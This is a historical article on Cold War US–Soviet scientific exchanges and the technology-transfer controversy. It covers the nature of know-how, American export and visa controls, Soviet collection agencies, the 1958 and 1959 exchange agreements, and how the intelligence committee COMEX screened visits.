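# Cold War US–Soviet scientific exchanges and the technology-transfer controversy

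## Background: science, know-how and the controls on them

In January 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange students, scholars and scientists, and visitors travelled in both directions under that agreement and its successors for the rest of the Cold War. The exchanges were controversial because of technology transfer, the passing of technical capability from one country to another by any route, legal or illegal. American officials feared that Soviet visitors were taking home knowledge that would be used in weapons. Many American scientists replied that little of military value left the country that way, and that shutting the visitors out would damage American research. The controversy peaked in 1982, when a panel under the physicist Dale Corson, after secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency, published the National Academies' *Scientific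 Communication and National Security*, usually called the Corson report.

### What a visitor can take home

A Soviet physicist who spent a year in an American semiconductor laboratory could learn theory, such as why a material behaves as it does, and news of the field, such as who was working on what and how far they had got. She could acquire equipment, which carries information in its design. She could also pick up know-how, the detailed practical knowledge of how to design, make or do something, which people mostly learn by working alongside those who have it.

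The National Academies panel separated these four because they are transferred in different ways. Theory and news spread through papers, letters and conversation. Equipment has to be shipped across a border. Most know-how does not appear in scientific papers, and people learn it through what the panel called "apprenticing", typically a long stay in which the visitor takes part in the research. This kind of transfer was a leading concern of the American intelligence agencies.

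The spread of a new gas laser, a case unrelated to the Soviet Union, clearly shows how hard it is to put know-how in writing. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of this laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in 1968. It uses carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure, and the main difficulty is keeping the electrical discharge even in such dense gas before it collapses into an arc. The Canadians kept the design classified for two years, then announced it, published papers and received visitors from all over the world. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built one of the simpler models could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working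 laser, or had gained staff from one.

The papers did not convey how short one wire had to be. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a builder with only the circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. The laser would not work because the long lead's inductance (the tendency of a wire to oppose a sudden change in current) was too high. Builders who had been inside another laboratory made a metal frame to hold the capacitor right next to the electrode, an arrangement that looks no different on a circuit diagram.

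The laser's makers withheld some information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the makers also did not fully understand their own machine. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A group that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Yet another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

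A rival who has only the journals may be stuck for a long time, which helps anyone who wants to keep know-how at home. But a host cannot withhold a detail that he does not know is important. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, lists five kinds of knowledge that pass by personal contact. Only one consists of tricks of the trade that somebody conceals or has no room to print. Another is the habit that a guest copies from a host without either of them noticing that anything of value has passed.

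In the case behind that later paper, know-how passed from Moscow to the West. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals kept vibrating for an exceptionally long time once set in motion. Early Russian work on sapphire had been for cruise-missile gyroscopes. Western physicists wanted the crystals for gravitational-wave detectors but could not reproduce the result. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, still without success. They succeeded in June 1999, after another week together. The Russians had long since published that the thread holding the crystal needed a film of fat, such as pork fat. But the Glasgow group had to learn by watching how much fat to use, and how many days of tiny adjustments to make before believing a disappointing reading.

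Two devices are not much to generalise from, and know-how is not a permanent barrier. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser. A visit mostly saves the visitor time, so the dispute over the exchanges was largely about lead time, or how long a rival would take to reach one's present capability.

### From visit to weapon

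The National Academies panel divided the path from seeking information to gaining military strength into four steps: an adversary tries to obtain information, the information reaches the adversary's country, engineers there absorb it into their own technology, and the country's military strength improves as a result. A visitor can therefore learn something without strengthening the adversary's military.

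Attempted acquisition, transfer, absorption and military gain are separate steps that are easy to confuse. A visitor who spends suspiciously long in the library on subjects outside his field has made an attempt, but he may find nothing that matters. Hardware or documents that reach Moscow are a transfer, but the recipients may not be able to use them, just as the people who built a laser from journal articles had a device that looked right but did not work. Absorption depends on the receiver, and the panel saw reasons to doubt the Soviet Union's ability to absorb what it acquired: weapon designers had weak incentives to innovate, secrecy kept scientists apart from one another, and the collection effort was so large that material was bound to go astray. But the Soviet leadership put a very high value on military strength and might push through these obstacles. Even absorbed technology may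 add little to military strength, or the country might have been able to get it from another source a year later.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reports that, by the Soviets' own count, their collectors met only about a third of the requests for Western hardware and documents each year, wholly or in part. Soviet military researchers used only about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents that arrived. The Pentagon published these numbers to show how dangerous the collection was, so they are unlikely to understate the danger.

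A Soviet radar that closely resembles an American one shows that something got through, but not how. The National Academies panel listed seventeen possible channels, including legal purchases, trade shows, bribery, equipment captured in war and academic exchange. To attribute a loss to academic exchange, an analyst would have to trace information from its American origin, through the exchange and into a particular military application, and do so in enough cases to support a general claim. The panel thought this would be difficult even within a single country, where an investigator could interview everybody involved. In 1982 there was fairly extensive evidence of Soviet attempts to acquire technology, but the evidence that they had gained militarily was fragmentary.

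### The American controls

The US government had several means of slowing the flow, and they fitted the four kinds of information unevenly.

Classification was the strictest control. Once an authorised official had marked information confidential, secret or top secret, nobody, American or foreign, could lawfully see it without both a clearance and an official need. But as the National Academies panel explained, officials could classify only information that the government owned or controlled, or that was produced by or for it. President Reagan's 1982 order also exempted basic research not clearly related to national security.

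Export controls also covered unclassified material. The Commerce Department ran the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for goods and technical data with both civilian and military uses. The State Department ran the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for arms and related data. Both defined "export" broadly. Under the EAR, letting a foreign visitor look over American equipment, or just talk with an engineer about it, could count as an export, and the host might need a licence. The EAR exempted published work, open conferences and most university teaching, but the only ITAR exemption of much use to scientists was for published data. In practice both offices dealt mainly with companies shipping hardware. State processed 35,800 applications in fiscal year 1981, and its officials guessed that universities accounted for five to ten a year at most.

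A Soviet buyer refused by the United States could try Japan or West Germany, so NATO members (except Iceland) and Japan coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through an informal committee, CoCom. Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, a background paper for the Corson panel, dates the committee to 1949. CoCom's members made decisions unanimously, worked from three secret lists (munitions, atomic energy and dual-use goods), and could not punish a government that didn't comply. Sweden and Switzerland, both important sources of technology, were not members.

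The government could also refuse a visitor a visa or admit the visitor on conditions. Courts almost never interfered with a refusal. Even so, according to the National Academies panel, consular officers seldom used visas to stop technical contacts, because they had too many applications, they knew too little about the applicants, and nobody had settled whether technology transfer was a permissible ground for refusal. Exchange visitors from communist countries got closer scrutiny because COMEX, the intelligence community's Committee on Exchanges, advised the State Department on them.

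Finally, an agency that paid for research could write conditions into the contract, such as a right to review papers before publication. This was attractive partly because it carried less legal risk than using export controls. The First Amendment protects scientific speech, and American courts are most hostile to rules that require permission before speaking, so using the EAR or ITAR to stop a physicist from publishing in the United States might well have been unconstitutional. A university that signed a contract had agreed to the restriction and could have refused the money.

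Most of these controls dated from a time when officials worried about hardware and documents. Licensing can stop a shipment and classification can keep a blueprint secret, but neither does much to limit what a visiting scientist learns from ten months of unclassified research in a laboratory. The Bucy report of 1976 distinguished active mechanisms of transfer, in which the donor teaches the receiver, from passive ones, in which the receiver gets only public information or a finished product. It put know-how at the centre of export policy, and after that officials found it hard to ignore the universities.

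### The Soviet collectors

A RAND study for the Corson panel identified two agencies that coordinated Soviet science and weapons development. The more powerful was the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), whose members included the heads of the main defence-manufacturing ministries. It coordinated military research and turned weapon designers' requests for Western documents and equipment into collection lists, with a priority and a budget for each item. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated the VPK's fund for this collection at about half a billion roubles a year, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. One item, documents on the American space shuttle's control system, had a budget of more than 50,000 roubles, about $140,000.

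The other coordinator was the State Committee for Science and Technology (GKNT), whose work was both open and secret. The CIA, in *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), described it as having a major role in arranging science agreements with other governments. It also decided how to spend scarce hard currency on legal purchases of Western technology for military use. When open or legal means failed, it asked Soviet intelligence to get the item secretly. It processed much of the acquired material and monitored how well the defence industries used it.

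The VPK gave its lists to the KGB, the state security service, and to the GRU, the intelligence arm of the general staff. East European intelligence services helped both. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* also lists the GKNT, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the Soviet Academy of Sciences as collecting agencies. The Academy ran many of the country's leading basic-research institutes and was the US National Academy of Sciences' partner in the exchange of scientists. But according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the KGB, the GRU and their East European partners obtained 60 to 70 percent of everything collected for the VPK, and about 90 percent of what Moscow judged most significant.

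The Academy and the GKNT, with which Americans negotiated scientific contacts, were also on the VPK's list of collectors. An American host could not tell from a visitor's institution whether a visit was for science or for collection, and some visits were presumably for both. The National Academies panel advised Americans to assume that almost all Soviet technical visitors had instructions about what to look for, and it was certain that they had to report when they got home. It reported a belief that "a significant fraction" had intelligence roles, so many of the others may have been scientists who filed their reports and returned to their work.

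### Openness and its price

The dispute arose because scientific publication and conversation help everyone who can follow them. After the Second World War, the US government released much of the research of the MIT Radiation Laboratory, its main centre for microwave radar. Wallerstein says the release enormously benefited universities and industry in the United States and abroad, including in the Soviet Union.

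By 1982 Frank Carlucci, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, thought the United States was gaining less than the Soviet Union from scientific exchanges. In a statement that the National Academies panel reprinted, he complained that the exchanges for the most part "have not been reciprocal" and that the Soviets exploited them in a centrally directed effort to improve their forces. The panel did not deny this effort, but it argued that controls would also slow American weapons development, industry and scientific training, because researchers advance by seeing and criticising each other's results. It preferred what it called "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy".

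Both sides accepted that the Soviet Union would learn something from open American research, but they disagreed about how quickly. If American researchers working in the open advance faster than Soviet engineers can absorb what leaks, openness preserves or even lengthens the American lead, but if absorption is quick, secrecy can delay the Soviets significantly. Quick absorption is most plausible where a laboratory technique goes almost straight into a factory. By the mid-1970s this was true of at least microelectronics, where, Wallerstein notes, fundamental physics was increasingly done alongside work on the production "recipes".

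## The 1958 agreement and the first exchanges, 1955–1967

Between 1936 and 1956 no American scholar could study in the Soviet Union. American universities and foundations offered fellowships during and after the war, but Soviet officials mostly did not reply. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors began to let delegations, musicians and a few doctors travel. In July 1955 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva, where the Americans pressed for lower barriers between East and West and the Soviet leaders warmly agreed. But when the Americans made seventeen proposals at a foreign ministers' conference that October, the Soviet side vetoed those that would have ended radio jamming, lifted controls on the press or opened information offices.

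Much of the evidence about the next few years comes from Robert Byrnes, a historian of Russia who helped found the university committee that ran the academic exchange. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (Byrnes, 1976) draws mainly on his experience with the committee. He knew its records well, but he had also spent years dealing with the Soviet officials he describes, and he is plainly exasperated with them.

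### What each government wanted

Soviet leaders wanted Western science and technology, and their 1956 five-year plan called for the greatest possible use of both. American help with polio vaccine after a 1955 epidemic in Moscow had already shown them the benefits of contact. The US National Security Council concluded in June 1956 that the Soviet Union might change peacefully and urged more contact.

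Negotiations opened in Washington on 29 October 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first Sputnik satellite. The Americans mainly wanted ideas to circulate. William Lacy, President Eisenhower's special assistant for East–West exchanges, asked for an end to jamming, censorship and travel controls, and hoped that universities and individuals would arrange their own periods of study. The Soviets mainly wanted to see how American industry worked, and their ambassador, Georgi Zarubin, proposed that 56 delegations make short tours in fields such as metallurgy, electronics, machine tools and plastics.

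Neither side got what it had asked for. The agreement of 27 January 1958 had fourteen sections, covering subjects including exhibitions, performers, athletes, doctors and farm specialists, and only one dealt with higher education. According to Byrnes, the State Department cared most about the section on radio and television broadcasts. That section was never carried out, as the department's intelligence bureau noted in an appraisal quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the second agreement.

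The 1958 agreement was an executive agreement, which a president can make without the Senate vote that a treaty needs. In *Statement by the President on the Agreement With the Soviet Union*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed it in three sentences and said the State Department had concluded it with the Soviet ambassador. Lacy had told the Soviets that the US government disliked the idea of a cultural agreement and had never signed one. A two-year term probably suited a reluctant government, because it could see how the Soviets behaved before renewing, and both sides could reset the numbers each time. The universities were also wary of a formal agreement, fearing that it would let some scholars through but entrench government control, and Byrnes thought events had proved them right.

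### Students instead of academicians

The Soviet government had asked for an exchange of senior scientists between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the US National Academy of Sciences. The State Department preferred to exchange junior scholars because American specialists on Russia were pressing for it. These specialists had trained a generation of students who had never seen the country, and they feared the opening might not last.

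The Soviets then offered to exchange ten graduate students a year between the universities of Moscow and Leningrad and those of Columbia and Harvard. The State Department got this raised to twenty from each country in 1958–59 and thirty in 1959–60, with half the places open to people from other universities. Participants usually stayed for a semester or an academic year. In the first year all had to be working towards a doctorate, but later the two sides also admitted people up to the age of 35 who had finished one, and they raised that limit to 40 in 1964.

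The Americans did not realise at the time that by choosing to exchange students, they were also choosing to deal with the Ministry of Higher and Specialized Secondary Education, to which Soviet universities belonged. These universities mainly taught. Most academic research took place in the institutes of the Academy of Sciences, where the ministry had no influence. As a result, Americans could seldom get into the Soviet institutes that would have served them best, while Soviet visitors worked in American universities, which did most of the academic research in the United States. Byrnes found it curious that none of the American founders had suggested bringing in the Academy.

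Later attempts to fix this failed. The second agreement, signed in November 1959, had an appendix allowing work in research institutes "where appropriate and possible", but the Americans never benefited from this provision. During a visit to Indiana in March 1961, a Soviet deputy minister agreed that his ministry would take the measures necessary to open more institutions. The translation he sent after returning to Moscow committed the ministry only to considering such measures.

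The agreement also did not settle whether one side could reject the other's nominees. Each side was to choose its own participants, and the State Department apparently believed that the other side would then have to admit them, but both governments turned people away throughout the exchange.

### The Inter-University Committee

The State Department had neither the staff nor the money to run an academic exchange, so it turned to the Inter-University Committee on Travel Grants. Twelve scholars from ten universities had set up the committee in February 1956 to send colleagues to the Soviet Union as tourists for thirty days. The founders chose a dull name partly to avoid newspaper attention. The committee paid for 41 such trips in 1956, 58 in 1957 and 38 in 1958. Its founders had no interest in receiving Soviet scholars and accepted an exchange only because the Soviet government would not otherwise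 allow Americans to stay for long.

Columbia University ran the committee's office until 1960, when Indiana University took over. The committee's membership grew from seven universities in 1956 to twenty-two in 1960 and forty in 1964. The Ford Foundation gave $200,000 to start the exchange, and the State Department added $10,500. By Byrnes's figures, the department supplied about 4 percent of the committee's budget in the first year and about a third from the fourth year on. The universities waived tuition and provided laboratory space, contributions he put at about a third of the programme's total cost. In 1969 the committee handed its work to the International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX).

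### A nomination from start to finish

An American doctoral student in Russian history who applied in the early 1960s to spend a year in Moscow had to have passed his general examinations, used up the sources available in the United States, and learned enough Russian to live in Moscow without difficulty. Every member of a selection committee read his application, and at least two members who had never met him or taught at his university interviewed him.

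The committee sent the name of each applicant still under consideration to his university's president, who had to vouch for his "political and emotional stability", and to the State Department, which ran a routine check of its files. If the department objected, an academic with a security clearance, trusted by both the committee and the department, read the file and made a binding decision. According to Byrnes, the department objected to 13 of 1,777 applicants under this arrangement. The academic reader overruled it in nine cases, and eight of those applicants went. In one of the cases, three senior American ambassadors who had served in Moscow had advised against letting the applicant go.

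The committee then sent the nominees' names, topics and academic records to the ministry in Moscow. The package for 28 nominees in May 1960 ran to a hundred pages, not counting transcripts. At this stage the student's topic mattered more than his ability. From 1958 to 1969 the Soviet government refused 55 of 390 American nominees, mostly because their topics were politically sensitive, which could include nineteenth-century foreign policy or religious sects. The ministry told an applicant interested in land rent on collective farms to read Khrushchev's speeches instead. It turned down a study of the Revolution of 1905 because, it said, nothing new remained to be found. It also refused five of the twelve Americans who wanted to study the Soviet economy, while the committee found places for all 26 Soviet economists with similar interests.

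The ministry shaped American research through more than its refusals, because scholars learned what not to ask for. Nobody applied to work on the purges, antisemitism or the lives of Soviet leaders.

Of the first 300 American students, 295 went to Moscow or Leningrad. This was partly what the Americans wanted, and in 1961–62 all fifty nominees asked for one of those two cities. Four times, the Soviet foreign ministry refused a visa to someone the education ministry had already accepted. In one case, the education ministry first said that the equipment the American needed was being overhauled, then said that a Chinese scholar was working in the same laboratory, and finally stopped answering.

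An American exchange student in Moscow had the status of a special graduate student and needed his Soviet adviser's support to travel or use archives. Many advisers were reluctant to give it because the archives had long been under police control. In 1958–59, one of the six Americans who sought archival material got it, late in the academic year. Six of ten succeeded in 1960–61, and nobody did in 1961–62. To take a research trip, a student needed approval from his adviser, then the university's foreign student office, then the police office that handled internal passports, and then Intourist, the state travel agency. One participant spent more than forty hours arranging a trip from Moscow to Leningrad that the ministry had approved before he arrived.

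The selection of Soviet visitors began inside the ministry, which appears to have asked for names in the fields the government cared about. Several visitors told Byrnes that they had not applied and had not known anyone was nominating them. The Soviet visitors were 34 years old on average, against 26 for the Americans. Their paperwork tended to arrive late and incomplete. In August 1958 the committee received scanty details about people due in five weeks. It next heard from Moscow on 23 November, when it got 72 hours' notice that the first fifteen were coming.

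The committee sent each Soviet nominee's papers to its member universities, any of which could decline. If several were willing, the committee chose the one best able to help him. The State Department also had to clear him for a visa, after consulting the Defense Department. From 1958 to 1969 it refused 47 of the 457 people nominated, often because their fields were close to military work. Universities could not take another 39, almost all because nobody there could supervise the project, such as one nominee's plan to build railway engines. In all, the American side turned away 86 people, more than the Soviet side did, although in some years the ministry nominated more people than there were places.

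A Soviet visitor who was admitted could travel freely within 25 miles of his university. He had to give the State Department a written itinerary four working days before any longer trip. In July 1962 the department abolished the closed areas for exchange participants, though some industrial and scientific sites stayed off limits. It also offered to drop its remaining restrictions if the Soviet government did the same, but received no reply. A good number of Soviet participants bought second-hand cars and toured the country.

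The committee sometimes retaliated. In 1961 the ministry refused an American nuclear physicist and then nominated two of its own. The committee offered to take both if Moscow would accept one American the following year, got no answer, and rejected both. In 1963, in response to three refusals it considered unjustified, it rejected three Soviet nominees in similar fields, and none of the six travelled. But the universities would not consider barring Soviet historians from studying recent American history, because they thought copying Soviet restrictions would damage their own principles. This left them little to bargain with except the number of scholars exchanged.

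### The interacademy agreement of 1959

The Soviet Academy got its exchange of senior scientists a year and a half after the main agreement. Detlev Bronk, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, visited Moscow in April 1958, partly at the State Department's request. He was reluctant to sign anything because he thought scientists should be able to work abroad without an organisation arranging it. The two academies were also badly matched, because the Soviet one ran research institutes while the American one was an honorary and advisory body with no laboratories.

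Bronk and his Soviet counterpart, Alexander Nesmeyanov, signed the agreement between their academies on 9 July 1959. The text, which is in the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), set quotas for 1959–60. Each academy would send about twenty prominent scientists to lecture and observe research, at least half of them academy members. Eighteen Soviet and seventeen American scientists would make one-month visits to learn about research in particular fields. Six from each country would stay for five or six months to do research, for a total of 32 months on each side. The sending academy had to give at least three months' notice of the problems that interested each visitor and the institutions he hoped to see. The sending academy paid his salary and fare, and the host paid for his lodging, medical care and research materials.

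For the short visits, the two academies asked for several of the same subjects, including low-temperature physics, radio astronomy, cancer biochemistry and influenza. The Soviets also wanted to see the latest American spectroscopic apparatus and work on automatic control, gas dynamics and aeroelasticity (how structures bend and vibrate in moving air). The Americans also asked about cosmic rays, lakes, weather prediction and igneous rocks. For longer stays, the Soviets chose subjects such as information theory and metallurgical processes, while the Americans chose solar physics, celestial mechanics and the conditioned reflexes of primates.

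The difference between these lists fits Byrnes's description of how the two academies chose people. The Soviet Academy identified fields in which the country was weak and sent selected scientists abroad to improve them, while the American academy tried to help any competent scientist who wanted to go. But one can read too much into the lists, since most of the Soviet requests were in biology and chemistry, and gas dynamics is a respectable academic subject as well as a useful one for missile designers.

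The second interacademy agreement, in March 1962, provided for about 25 scientists from each side to stay for three to ten months, up to 150 months in all over two years. It also provided for twenty lecturers and ten shorter survey visits. The academies kept these numbers in 1964 but, at American insistence, stopped naming the fields in advance. The exchange stayed at about that size for the next decade.

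### Historians for engineers

The academic exchange was far more lopsided. About 80 percent of the Soviet nominees worked in science or technology and about 10 percent in the humanities. Only 10 percent of the Americans who went between 1958 and 1975 were scientists. In the exchange's first seven years, the committee sent 83 historians to the Soviet Union, and the ministry sent 17 people to study American history.

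Soviet policy only partly explains this imbalance. The American founders had reserved the first year's places for specialists on Russia, reasoning that scientists could do their work anywhere, while specialists on Russia needed archives that were only available there. American scientists were also not keen to go. Byrnes reports that most thought the United States was ahead and that they could follow Soviet work well enough through journals. Few knew Russian. The committee began to encourage young scientists in December 1958, once it realised whom the Soviets were sending, and it sent three science students in the second year, but the proportions never changed much.

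In Congress, Michael Feighan of Ohio and John Rooney of New York, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the State Department's budget, often complained that Soviet scientists worked on important problems in American laboratories while Americans read ancient Russian history in Soviet libraries. In a Harris poll published in December 1963, 69 percent of Americans approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34 percent approved of exchanging scientists and engineers, and 54 percent opposed it. The State Department urged the committee to make half of the American participants scientists and to limit scientists to half of the Soviet participants. The committee refused, saying that it did not believe in quotas, that few American scientists were qualified or interested, and that the ministry would use a quota to impose its own restrictions.

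The critics were right that the two groups had very different opportunities. A year of hands-on work in an American laboratory gave Soviet visitors a much better chance to pick up know-how than a year in a Leningrad reading room gave Americans. But the mix of fields shows only what Soviet visitors could have learned, and Byrnes traces no case in which their research was used in a Soviet weapon. The exchange also benefited the United States, which had very few people who had lived in the Soviet Union and could interpret its politics from first-hand experience. Byrnes thought the exchange was justified mainly by the teaching and research that Americans did after they returned.

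### How politics moved the numbers

The academic exchange was always small. It grew from twenty places on each side in 1958–59 to thirty the next year and fifty by 1961–62. The ministry nominated 63 people for the fifty places in 1961–62, and the committee placed 47 of them. The next year the committee placed 46 of 58. In the 1964 negotiations it cut the number of places to forty. American applications rose from 60 in the first year to 127 for 1964–65, then fell to 104, 98 and 84 over the next three years. The academic exchanges as a whole were smaller in 1967 than in any earlier year, 30 percent below the average of the previous nine.

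Byrnes concluded that the number of people exchanged followed political relations with a lag of about two years. Relations improved in 1962 and 1963, when the two governments agreed to ban most nuclear tests, and American participation in all the exchange programmes peaked in 1964 and 1965. Relations then worsened over Vietnam and the Middle East, and participation dropped. Participation also lagged behind détente, which he dated from 1969, and did not rise substantially until 1973.

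The pattern is plausible, but scheduling accounts for some of the lag. The governments fixed quotas for two years at a time, and the committee chose people many months before they travelled, so numbers could not have changed quickly. The 1964 cut also fits the theory poorly. Byrnes groups it with the chill that followed Khrushchev's removal, but the governments signed that agreement in February 1964, eight months before he fell. Elsewhere Byrnes gives a more direct explanation, that the committee reduced the programme because the ministry kept refusing its nominees and confining the rest to two cities.

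Politics affected how visitors were treated much faster than it affected how many came. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. That summer, during the pilot's trial, it expelled two American exchange participants, three Britons and a Frenchman, and it delayed placing the Americans due in the autumn. A Harvard professor who had come on a direct exchange between Harvard and Leningrad University never got inside the university building.

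### Who should direct the exchange

Byrnes thought that universities, rather than the government, should decide who went and what they studied. Governments run exchanges for political reasons, he argued, and scholars who take part for those reasons produce worse scholarship and lose the trust of their hosts. He also thought political direction would defeat its own purpose. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State for most of the 1960s, had remarked that the academic exchange had more impact inside the Soviet Union than any other programme. Byrnes believed this was because the people running it were not aiming for political impact.

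Rusk's remark is one official's impression, and nobody had measured the impact. The selection of participants is better evidence for Byrnes's case. If the State Department had made the final decisions, eight scholars would have lost their places, including one in 1959 who went on to spend a successful year in the Soviet Union. The committee was also firm with Moscow. In the autumn of 1959, when Eisenhower was keen to expand contacts, the department proposed exchanging 85 scholars a year, but the universities wanted to wait until the Soviets had improved access to archives and travel.

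State Department officials, however, saw the committee as an interest group, much like businessmen who wanted to trade with Moscow, and thought it likely to confuse its own ambitions with the national interest. The origins of the exchange partly support this view. Specialists on Russia had pressed for a programme that suited their students, which locked the Americans into dealing with a weak ministry, an outcome Byrnes himself regretted.

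Independence also left the Americans divided. The committee, the National Academy of Sciences and the American Council of Learned Societies negotiated with Moscow separately. The Council ran a small exchange of its own for senior scholars in the humanities and social sciences. The Soviet government coordinated its side centrally and could fill the programmes with scientists while keeping American historians out of the Soviet Academy's institutes. Between 1959 and 1965 the committee made five proposals for closer cooperation, ranging from a common application form to a single public corporation, but the other two bodies agreed only to overlapping advisory committees. The National Academy had the least reason to join forces, since its members had more research money than the historians and Soviet scientists were already eager to work with them.

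## How US intelligence screened and used the exchanges

The State Department decided which Soviet visitors to admit, but it relied on the intelligence agencies to tell it what a visitor might learn in a particular laboratory. Their advice came through an interagency committee, later called COMEX, which tried both to limit what Soviet visitors took home and to get as much intelligence as possible from the exchanges. These aims could conflict, because getting an American into a closed Soviet institute often meant letting a Soviet visitor into an American one.

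### From farm tours to COMEX

The CIA collected intelligence from exchanges before it had a formal role in screening them. In 1955, after a Soviet farm delegation toured the Iowa cornfields, the White House asked the agency for all the intelligence it had obtained from the visitors. According to the CIA's *Informal History* of the committee, the answer came from the agency's Contact Division, which gathered information from willing Americans. Some of the division's sources were scientists with private invitations to the Soviet Union. The division's chief saw their trips as a rare chance to learn about a priority target. He asked for a government statement approving the trips because the scientists feared that a visit to Moscow would count against them at home.

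In 1955 an interdepartmental committee recommended attaching sponsors, interpreters and monitors to each visiting Soviet group to watch and report on it. The memorandum *East-West Exchanges and Internal Security*, from the CIA's files, calls this workable for a small programme. But in June 1956 President Eisenhower approved a larger one, under which the intelligence agencies would advise the State Department on proposed exchanges and collect intelligence from American participants, while the FBI would handle internal security.

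By then the Intelligence Advisory Committee, through which the agencies coordinated their work, already had a Standing Committee on Exchanges. William Bundy of the CIA chaired it, and his colleague Guy Coriden was its executive secretary. The other members came from the State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Joint Staff, the Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI. The secretariat was in the CIA's Contact Division because the agency saw exchanges mainly as a source of intelligence. The committee also suggested exchanges for the United States to propose. Washington had approved so few topics of its own that the programme was tilting towards Soviet requests.

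The committee was reorganised several times, but its work changed little. The US Intelligence Board took it over in 1959, and the Commerce Department joined that July because it controlled exports of technical data. In 1963 President Kennedy wanted fewer committees, so the government abolished this one and gave the same members the same duties as an "advisory group". The Board's *Interim Report of the Ad Hoc Intelligence Group on Exchanges* (1974) recommended a permanent Committee on Exchanges, or COMEX. According to the report, the FBI took no part in the predecessor group, although the CIA history lists it as a member in the 1950s. The FBI may have dropped out in between, and in any case it had its own channel to the State Department.

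In September 1981 McMahon, the CIA's head of analysis, proposed placing COMEX under a new committee on technology transfer (*Technology Transfer Organizations*, 1981), and the draft directive that followed made it a subcommittee. This put a body that had started in a collection office under officials whose main worry was technology loss. The new committee's draft charter still covered both screening and collection. It included judging the likely technical gain or loss from a visit and arranging to brief American participants before they left and debrief them (question them about what they had seen) when they returned.

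### How the State Department reached a decision

A draft of the committee's governing directive, the CIA's *Coordination and Exploitation of East-West Exchange Program* (1962), called for an estimate of the intelligence and technology the United States stood to gain or lose from an exchange, along with recommendations on itineraries. The CIA's scientific intelligence and economic research offices usually gave their views, and the committee combined these with other agencies' comments into one estimate.

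From 1963 the State Department also received a "military security opinion" from the armed services. The opinion covered only whether a visitor would come into contact with work under a Defense Department contract. A laboratory could therefore pass the military check and still worry the intelligence committee, because much useful technology had no Pentagon funding. The Atomic Energy Commission kept control of its own sites. According to a paper in the CIA files, long visits there by people from the Soviet bloc needed the commission's specific approval, although the commission accepted that the State Department made the final decision on whether a scientific exchange was desirable.

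The State Department weighed this advice against its diplomatic aims and could approve a visit, change it, delay it or refuse it. A run of Soviet requests in 1962 shows most of these outcomes. McGrath, in *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*, described the episode for the CIA's classified journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Soviet negotiators had declined to include an exchange of automation specialists in the 1962–63 agreement. Then, starting in January, five requests arrived that all concerned computers:

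- The director of the Soviet Academy's computing centre pressed New York University to take two scientists for two months. The State Department held the visit up while it reviewed what the Soviets would offer in return, and had still not approved it when McGrath wrote.
- A Soviet student asked to attend a computer conference in Los Angeles. The department refused.
- A professor at Illinois received a letter about hosting a "scientific worker" from Yerevan for extended study of computer technology. The department took no action, again pending a review of reciprocity.
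- A Soviet education delegation wanted to add an IBM site to its tour, and an embassy official asked IBM directly. The department refused and told the embassy to send such requests to it in future.
- An economist, M. M. Golansky, proposed a long itinerary to see how Americans used computers in economic planning. He was competent in his field and had a record of involvement with Soviet intelligence. The department cut his trip to a short tour of eastern university computer centres that did only unclassified work.

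A central committee had the advantage of seeing all five requests, any one of which might have looked harmless on its own. Even Golansky was admitted, on a reduced programme. McGrath chose the case to show the system working, but he conceded that one success did not prove the screeners always caught such moves. The case also shows that the department was bargaining as well as guarding secrets, since it made two of the requests depend on reciprocity.

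### The 1982 figures

The best public figures on COMEX's work come from six members of the Corson panel who held the highest security clearances and met intelligence officials twice in the spring and early summer of 1982. Their *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) reports that COMEX formally reviewed only about 7 percent of the programmes it screened, because it judged that the rest posed no significant problem. COMEX found significant technology-transfer problems in about a third of those it reviewed, and "some" concerns in perhaps half.

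| COMEX's judgement | Share of reviewed programmes | Share of all screened programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Formally reviewed | 100% | 7% |
| Significant problems | about 1/3 | 7% × 1/3 ≈ 2.3% |
| "Some" concerns | perhaps 1/2 | 7% × 1/2 = 3.5% |

Out of every 1,000 programmes, COMEX reviewed about 70 and found significant problems in about a third of those, or 23. It had some concern about half, or 35, but the wording leaves open whether that half includes the third with significant problems. If the two groups are separate, COMEX had concerns about roughly 58 programmes in total. When COMEX had concerns, the government most often suggested a change to the research programme or itinerary, and the visit went ahead.

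These small numbers measure what the screeners expected, not what visitors took home. COMEX set aside 93 percent of programmes without a formal review, and a low rate of concern could mean either that most visits were harmless or that a small staff looked at them briefly. Counting programmes also gives a week of lectures the same weight as a year in a semiconductor laboratory, so a few bad decisions could outweigh hundreds of good ones.

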